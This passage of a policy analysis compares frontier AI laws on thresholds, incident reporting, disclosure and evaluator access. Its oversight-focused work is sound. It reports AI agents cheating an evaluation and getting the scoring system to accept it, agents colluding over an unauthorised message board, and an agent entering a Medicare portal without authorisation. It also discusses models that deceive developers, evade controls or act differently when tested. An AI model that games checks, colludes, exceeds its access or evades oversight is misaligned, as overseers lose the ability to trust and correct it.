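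The rules differ mainly on who can read what developers disclose. The AI Office receives a Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws require them. California and New York require developers to publish more, but let them redact trade secrets and anything that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An international standard could combine the two approaches by requiring a public summary with marked redactions and a full version for an authority.

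### Which models a threshold would catch

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Their fuller duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A common estimate of an ordinary language model's training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The other figures in the table are those AI21 Labs and Meta published for their own models and Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 3.

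| Model | Training operations | EU line (10^25) | State line (10^26) | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs' flagship in the 2024 transparency index | 6.0 × 10^23 | Below | Below | Makes no difference |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Makes no difference |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below | Yes, but makes no difference |
| xAI's Grok 3 | Several times 10^26 | Above | Above | Yes, counting affiliates |

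Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, yet Llama 3.1 falls outside the state laws because the revenue test applies only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold. Compute thresholds also miss developers that get more out of less computing. DeepSeek-V3 falls below both thresholds, although it competed with the leading models of its time.

A start-up with revenue of $80 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would face the EU's duties for systemic-risk models, perhaps in a simplified form. In California it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or the results of its risk tests. The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but a developer's low revenue does not make its model less dangerous. New York's original bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations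 with a training cost above $100 million, as MultiState notes. The amendment introduced the revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says may make it easier for large developers to comply in both states.

The EU's threshold, by contrast, could cover too many models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. They recommended that the Commission raise the threshold, let developers contest the presumption quickly, and look into measures of capability. To keep its definitions current, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year.

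For the closed models of 2026, outsiders often have no training compute figure to compare with the legal thresholds. If the developer does not publish the number of parameters, the amount of data, or the hardware and training time, an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of three. With an estimate of 8 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but the model could be on either side of California's. The developer knows the answer and has to comply if the law applies. A customer or a foreign government can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing is exempt or is breaking the law.

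A drafter can reduce this problem by requiring developers to declare their compute band to an authority. A second trigger could cover any model that performs as well as those already above the compute threshold, unless its developer shows that the risks are lower. Performance can't be the only trigger, because nobody knows it until training is well advanced, and by then the developer may already be using the model internally. Developers can plan their compute before training starts, so they can know in advance whether a rule will apply.

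### Reporting serious incidents

An incident clause has to settle what counts, how fast the developer must report, who receives the report, and what happens with near misses.

The clause should also specify whether it covers models or the products built on them. The AI Act has separate duties for each. The European Commission's draft guidance on incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), explains that Article 73 applies to high-risk systems and Article 55 to general-purpose models with systemic risk. If a diagnostic tool built on a general-purpose model injured patients, the maker of the tool and the developer of the model might both have to report the incident. The Commission tries to follow the reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wherever possible. That framework could supply the common vocabulary an international clause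 needs.

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Three of the four categories require harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters) that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no harm results, but only when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

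The Code's deadlines also cover serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights, as well as serious cybersecurity breaches. They apply even if the developer only thinks it reasonably likely that its model was involved. If an agent broke into another company's servers and copied data but hurt nobody, a signatory would probably have to report it to the AI Office. The developer would have to report it to California only if it also met the state's test for deception.

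The Code sets its deadlines by severity. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Their first report describes what happened and what they intend to do. They update it every four weeks and add an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. California allows 15 days from discovery for everything except an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which developers must report within 24 hours. New York has the same 24-hour rule but allows only 72 hours for other incidents, and the time runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This wording is better because a company can't postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation.

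Who else can learn from a failure depends on who receives the report. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Both states exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, but California will publish anonymised digests from 2027 and New York from 2028. The Californian authorities may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but not to foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. International principles could add most by committing each authority to warn its counterparts abroad when other developers or countries face the same weakness.

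None of the three sets of rules has a separate deadline for reporting near misses. The Code treats them as a reason to update a Model Report, and calls for data on them when they are part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. A drafter who wants near misses reported, as Guterres does, could ask developers to submit them in a batch every quarter, so that urgent warnings don't get lost among minor ones. The Code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing is also worth copying. Without it, a company's lawyers have good reason to advise against reporting a failure that hurt nobody.

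### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The developer learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The table shows the reporting deadlines that existing rules would have set if the event had met each rule's definition. The deadlines depend on which day in August the developer learned of the access, so the table gives them for both 1 August and 31 August.

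| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline if learned on 1 August | Deadline if learned on 31 August | Was 10 September in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incident | 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Only if the developer learned of it on or after 26 August |
| RAISE Act, critical safety incident (not yet in force) | 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No, 7 to 37 days late |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 6 August | 5 September | No, 5 to 35 days late |
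| EU Code, disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3 August | 2 September | No, 8 to 38 days late |

But the definitions may have mattered more than the deadlines. Under either state law, an agent getting into a portal without injuring anyone is a critical safety incident only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way the laws describe. Without such deception, California's reporting deadline would not have applied, and New York's would not apply to a similar event next year. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits better, but it is doubtful that the Code obliges a developer to tell EU regulators about a victim in the United States.

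The reporting deadlines also don't cover most of the delay, because they all start when the developer learns what happened, which took between 44 and 74 days. Shorter deadlines would not have reduced that delay, but a duty to keep and review records of what agents do outside their test environments might have. The Code moves in this direction by asking signatories to track relevant information before an incident occurs, because that information may otherwise be lost or overwritten.

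The general deadlines also do not require developers to report to the organisation whose system the agent entered. A report under SB 53 would have gone to California's emergency office, which may inform the federal government but does not have to. An international clause should require developers to warn the affected organisation at once, so that it can close the security gap and check what the agent saw.

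### How much developers disclose now

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which shows how much developers disclose when the law does not require it. For each edition, the researchers score each company's disclosures about its main model against 100 indicators, and the company can respond before publication.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average | Lowest and highest score | Weakest areas |
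|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public material that the researchers collected | 37 | 12 and 54 | Training data, data labour, computing costs, effects on society |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies, often with new facts | 58 | Highest 85 | Training data, including copyright, licences and personal information |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies; the researchers compiled the other 6 | 41 | 14 and 95 | Training data, training compute, use of the model, effects on society |

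The range for 2023 comes from Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from a change of method. According to Wan and colleagues, the researchers asked companies to fill in a report, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several stated that they used no human labour to create training data. This suggests that companies had not disclosed some information because nobody had asked for it, and that a standard form can increase disclosure considerably even without penalties.

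The method depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, however. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 under the new indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared, including AI21 Labs, which reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

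Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about how the developer made it. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models. The companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher, and on data, compute and other inputs they earned about five times as many points as the rest. This may be because business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract.

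The index measures openness rather than safety, and it weights every indicator equally, so disclosing an organisational chart counts as much as disclosing the overlap between training data and test questions. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), is also getting old. It covers models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3, which the researchers scored before SB 53 came into force. A new edition would show whether the law has improved disclosure in the weakest areas. The law probably won't have done much for training data or compute, because it does not require companies to disclose them.

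### How disclosure goes wrong

A system card, the developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, is of little use to a customer who has already built a product on the model. In 2025, critics complained that Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro too late. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure before or at deployment, which they define as making the model available to a third party for use, so a developer can't postpone the duty by calling a launch a "preview". But the definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and a company could describe a large preview as an evaluation. A drafter could close this gap by limiting the number of outside users allowed under the exception. The Code lets a signatory deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting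 in good faith and receives an interim report without delay.

Disclosures made on time may still be impossible to check. If a system card says only that a model "refused 99% of dangerous requests", the reader can't tell who wrote the requests, how many there were, or whether the testers tried to get around the refusals. Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation by a large developer and $3 million for later ones. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. To prove a violation, the state would need to know the actual test results, which the published summary may not include.

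A long system card can also contain little that helps a reader judge the model. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that SB 53 sets no specific standards for disclosures, and that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework. New York changed the wording to require a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject. This is an improvement, but the company still decides how much detail is enough.

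A standard could instead prescribe a few facts for every important test:

- the version of the model, its tools, and whether its safeguards were switched on;
- who ran the test, for how long, and with how many attempts;
- the result, with a comparison such as an earlier model or a human expert;
- the result that would have led the developer to delay or restrict the release.

The last fact is the most valuable because readers can use it to judge whether the test could have changed the decision to release the model.

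Even a good disclosure does not oblige anyone to act on it. In September 2026, the main sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on developers to negotiate a common framework for pacing development, which third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their laws contain no such framework. The sponsors did not want it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

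## What access outside evaluators and researchers would need

Outsiders can check a developer's disclosures only by examining the model or the records behind the published results. The Call for Control requests "sufficient access" for them, which could mean an ordinary chatbot account or permission to work alongside the developer's engineers.

In 2024, the access outside evaluators had was usually closer to that of a chatbot account. Evaluation was voluntary and at the companies' discretion, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), so its quality varied and evaluators without ties to a company got limited access. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, wrote in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that outsiders can do some evaluations without a developer's cooperation but sometimes need access to the system.

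### Six levels of access

Two earlier papers set out most of the argument for deeper access. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), found that public interfaces didn't give researchers the access they needed for much of their work. They proposed research interfaces that give approved outsiders more control over a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), compared black-box access, where an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, with access to a model's inner workings and to information about how the developer built and deployed it. They concluded that the deeper forms allow much more scrutiny, and that auditors should always state which form they had.

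For a drafter it helps to divide this range more finely, because each level answers a different question and puts different secrets at risk.

An evaluator using the **public interface** sends prompts and reads the answers, like any customer. This shows what an ordinary user can get the product to do. It requires little beyond usage fees and the evaluator's time, and it reveals nothing that a customer couldn't already obtain. But the evaluator can't distinguish the model from its filters. If the product refuses to discuss a pathogen, either could be responsible, and the evaluator can't tell how much the model knows. The developer may also change the product during the test, or suspend the account for sending the prompts that a safety test requires.

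**An interface with safeguards off** gives the evaluator a version of the model without filters, and sometimes one that the developer never trained to refuse. The evaluator can then measure what the model could do for someone who got around its protections. Running the same test on the normal version shows how much difference the safeguards make. The developer has to maintain the extra version and support its users. The main danger is that the answers might include usable instructions for an attack, so the evaluator needs vetted staff and secure storage. For the same reason, a stolen password would do more harm than usual.

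**Reasoning text and logs.** Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers often see only a summary. The full text can show whether a model that scored well solved the problem or cheated, and whether it treated the task as a possible test. Logs from earlier runs show behaviour that the evaluator did not provoke. This material can run to millions of pages, so evaluators also need software to search it. A rival could use the reasoning text to train a competing model, and logs of real use can contain customers' private data. The reasoning text is also imperfect evidence, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

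**Weights and activations.** Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes while processing an input. An evaluator with access to these and the weights can look for signs of deception that don't appear in the output, or train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. The case for this level of access has become stronger as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), a British evaluation organisation, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests could behave well during an evaluation and differently after release. This work needs specialists and a lot of computing power, and its methods are still immature. It also risks the most damaging kind of leak, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model indefinitely without the developer's permission. Evaluators can avoid taking a copy by running their experiments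 on the developer's machines and taking away only the results.

**Training records and staff** help explain why a model behaves as it does. An evaluator can compare checkpoints (versions saved during training) to find when an unwanted behavior appeared, then ask the engineers what they changed. The burden is mainly on the engineers' time. The training method could leak, and a competitor would probably want it more than anything except the weights. An evaluator who later joins a rival also takes that knowledge along. OpenAI's rules for outside assessors, outlined in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, therefore cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

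An **embedded evaluator** works inside the developer with access comparable to that of staff, and can check whether the company does what it says it does, including whether its monitoring software covers every internal use of a model and how people respond when an alarm goes off. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on such procedures as much as on the model, and that some of the worst may arise during internal use, long before release. Testing the finished model comes too late for those. Embedding takes months of work on both sides and exposes nearly all of a company's secrets. Another drawback is that evaluators and staff who share an office for a year may start to think alike.

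Not every evaluation needs the deepest access. A health regulator can use the public interface to test whether a chatbot gives safe advice about dosages. But an evaluator can't use that interface to check a claim that a model never tried to evade its developer's controls during training.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face gave outsiders a reason to examine records from inside a frontier developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, sent two staff members to OpenAI along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, trying to form an independent understanding of how the agents had behaved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

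Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the review's findings that the agents found a general way to cheat in their evaluation within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. OpenAI defined those seven days as the period of the incident, but Redwood Research gives the review's scope as starting on 26 June. An evaluator with a customer account could have learned none of this, because the agents were in an internal test and the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

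The review took three people six days, or at most 18 person-days, which is much less than a full investigation would take. METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether agents deceived people, whether separate copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further under other circumstances. It also wants them to trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would remove those causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The reviewers could describe what the agents did, but they would have needed far more time to say confidently why training had produced such agents or whether OpenAI's fixes would last.

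Readers also have to trust the investigators about what is missing. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Other evaluators should include a similar statement, so that readers can learn whether the redactions matter without seeing the redacted material. Such a statement can't cover evidence that the investigators never saw.

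A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a law requiring, after severe incidents, the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States. The comparison is fair in that METR needed OpenAI's consent to investigate, while a crash investigator does not need the airline's. But a voluntary review can begin within weeks, and few public investigators have the necessary skills.

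METR has long had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Donors therefore cover most of the cost of its work.

### From the September pledges to the November contracts

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company's offices. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that they would get desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's editorial control, as well as what access they had or had not received. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI that day and spoke of "employee-like access".

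Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with the terms it considered necessary. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings.
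2. Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board directly, and developers may redact reports only for a limited time and for listed reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
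4. Developers should not retaliate when findings are unflattering, and evaluators need funding that would continue in that case.
5. Access should match that of the developer's own highly privileged staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant employees. Sensitive data of customers and other third parties may stay closed.

The signatories have an interest in the outcome. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) names METR among the Forum's members, and organisations that evaluate models benefit from rules requiring more evaluation. But the signatories also know best how a company can obstruct a test, and several of the conditions would make their own work more open to criticism. The Forum describes embedding as a complement to wider access for independent researchers, which suggests it isn't trying to keep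 the work for its members.

OpenAI published its own terms on 22 September, with four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about the company's conduct, because a software update can't fix that.

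Negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would expose trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems.

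Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. Those in the highest tier, including METR, get access similar to an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

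OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the resulting arrangements with the Forum's conditions. The information on METR at Anthropic comes from Reuters, and the information on Transluce comes from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The information on Apollo comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

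| | Forum's conditions | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who do comparable work | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| Limits | Sensitive data of customers and other third parties | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything further needs OpenAI's approval | Before a substantive talk with staff not approved in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI |
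| Publication | Full editorial control; temporary redactions for listed reasons | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may question publicly | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models; redaction of non-public information | Two reports; redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| People and time | No figure | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |

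METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions. Its exclusion of model architecture is a breach only if Anthropic's own risk assessors can see the architecture, since the Forum asks only that outside evaluators get the same access as those staff. Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control has mostly been kept for METR, because Anthropic can't veto its findings, though it can require redactions. The promise has been kept less well for the other evaluators, who have less access and, in SecureBio's case, need permission to publish.

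Altman has not kept his promise so far. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations matter because staff tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked.

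OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to more employees and can request an official statement about something they have learned informally. OpenAI's agreements do give assessors substantial access. METR can set its own priorities in examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI and Transluce also plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment early in 2027. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he points out that OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier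 and stronger pledge.

Apollo's terms limit what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, Apollo may publish this only if it can establish the fact independently, for example from logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so the public learns that something is missing but not what it is. The clause protects OpenAI from publication of office rumours, but it also gives the company control over evidence that documents don't contain.

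The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models matters more, because outsiders know least about these models. Transluce will examine at least one and give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can publish nothing about the model. A drafter could at least require a short public statement of whether an internal model passed or failed a named test, which would reveal few secrets.

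Independence is also uncertain, because Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI covers the cost of computing power and equipment. Goodfire, by contrast, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists Goodfire's tasks as debugging and alignment during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but an international text should not count it as independent evaluation.

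### When access produces evidence

More access does not automatically lead to better knowledge. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point and addresses how to ensure that the companies' new openness produces useful results. There are good reasons to worry that it won't, and some come from the evaluators themselves.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a complete system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. Because a model's tools also affect the result, OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state which claim the test setup was meant to examine. Similarly, Stanford HAI's *Validating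 Claims About AI* suggests that policymakers ask what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

An agent can pass a large test without a single failure and still fail often in use. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 3,000 varied tasks and it never misbehaves. If the agent misbehaves in a share *p* of all tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The clean result therefore still allows for a failure in one task in 1,000. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, that could mean up to 1,000 failures daily. This estimate also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model acts the same way in both, though evaluation awareness makes the second assumption doubtful.

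Deeper access can provide a larger sample, however. Someone allowed to search the logs of real use can examine millions of tasks instead of 3,000, and those tasks are not tests. Such access makes much better evidence possible, though it is not evidence in itself.

The slogan also applies less to companies than to models. Predicting how a model will act in new circumstances is a hard scientific problem, but checking whether a company ran a test before releasing a model, or whether its monitoring covers all internal use, is closer to ordinary auditing. An evaluator with access to the records can often do it in a day. If evaluators may publish a company's refusals, readers can draw conclusions from those too. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

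In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic names expertise and independence among the things evaluators need. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, adds repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability is difficult to combine with secrecy, because no other laboratory can repeat a test done behind closed doors on an unreleased model. The Forum's demand for several evaluators partly solves this problem, because two organisations with the same access can run each other's tests without publishing them.

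OpenAI's own staff had more access than any outside evaluator, and the July attack still happened. A clause that grants access should therefore hold evaluators' reports to the same standard as a developer's own, including the requirement to state what result would have changed the conclusion.

### Researchers without a contract

Most people who find flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer. They are academics, journalists and independent specialists, and they are valuable mainly because they choose their own questions. Contracted evaluators look at what their contracts cover, so outsiders can find problems that nobody thought to include. For example, a linguist in Nairobi may notice that a model's safeguards fail in Swahili.

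These people rarely need model weights or on-site access, but they do need permission, because developers' terms of service generally forbid the kinds of prompts that safety tests use. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), found that researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a model in good faith under stated rules. The promise needs to cover bans as well as lawsuits, because a researcher who loses their account can't finish the study.

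Several developers give selected researchers free credits to use their models. Longpre and colleagues considered such programmes a poor substitute, because they are small, reach only part of the research community and let the company choose who takes part. A company may also be slow to renew the credits of someone who has embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or giving rejected applicants a transparent way to appeal. A workshop that researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped to organise in October 2024 reached similar conclusions. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers wanted stronger legal and technical protection, standard procedures and shared terms. They noted that software security already had legal protections and rewards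 for people who report flaws.

Developers have some reason to be cautious, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher, and a promise never to suspend an account would make abuse easier. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions, such as leaving other people's data alone and reporting a dangerous flaw to the developer before publishing it.

Outside researchers also need somewhere to send their reports. OpenAI has opened a public channel for problems in model behaviour, separate from the one for ordinary software faults, according to SecurityBrief. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days and asks people to keep the details private until it has a fix. Without a deadline for the fix, such a request could keep a researcher silent for months. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) went further and called for a standard report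 form, disclosure programmes with a broad scope, and a way to pass reports to every developer they concern. Passing reports between developers matters most for an international text, and would do for outsiders' findings what the scientists' proposed registry would do for incidents.

The EU's Code of Practice already has a version of most of this. Its signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models before release, unless the model is similar to one whose safety they have already established or they searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its reasoning text where it exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for applications and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow a list of rules.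 They also may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. A drafter could adopt this deadline almost unchanged. The Code is the best existing text on the subject, but its weakness is that the developer still judges evaluators' applications.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. To see non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data safe. The regulator then requests the data from the platform. The platform can ask for changes to the request if the data would reveal trade secrets or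 create a security risk, but it must propose another way to meet the request.

Access under the EU's Digital Services Act has been slow to arrive. The largest platforms came under the Act in August 2023, but the detailed rules for non-public data took effect only on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply directly to the platforms for public data, but in October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

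The precedent supports having a regulator, rather than the company, decide who qualifies for access. It also suggests that a right of access needs a timetable and a penalty from the start. The analogy is limited because a frontier model without safeguards might help someone build a weapon, which records of what people posted can't do. A regulator could reasonably approve a university department for the public interface and reasoning text, but require much more of the same people before approving deeper access.

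### What an access clause must settle

Developers should not be the only ones choosing who examines their models, since Reuters found that experts already see this as a threat to independence. A practical compromise is for an outside body to keep a list of qualified organisations, from which it picks one evaluator and the developer picks another. Academic researchers need a lighter procedure, and a government's testing institute may also need permission from another state.

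A drafter should base the access that outside evaluators and researchers get on the claims a developer makes. If a developer states that its model can't help a beginner make a weapon, the clause should give them access to the version without safeguards. If it states that training did not teach the model to deceive, the developer must make the checkpoints and training records available. Tying access to claims is easier to defend than demanding "full access", and it requires more access when developers claim more. But it also gives developers a reason to claim less, so the clause needs a short list of claims that every developer of a frontier model must address.

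The July attack has made the timing of access more important. Access that begins a few weeks before release misses internal use, so for the most capable models it should begin during training. After a serious incident, a developer should preserve its records and give investigators access within days.

The METR arrangement at Anthropic is a usable model for publication terms. The developer has no veto, redactions are narrow, and the evaluator can dispute them in public. The arrangement needs a time limit, such as the Code's 30 business days. Security rules should cover staff vetting, work on the developer's own equipment, and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Developers can normally withhold customers' personal data.

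Developer fees and donations both create problems for outside evaluators. An evaluator paid by the developer may hope for another contract, and one who relies on donors may run out of money or share the donors' views. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that an independent body distributes, so that no company can punish an unwelcome report by withholding a fee. Researchers from smaller countries could apply to the same fund for computing credits.

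The existing contracts are weakest on appeal. When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board. No one outside OpenAI and its foundation decides. An international text could add a small independent panel, with a clause along these lines:

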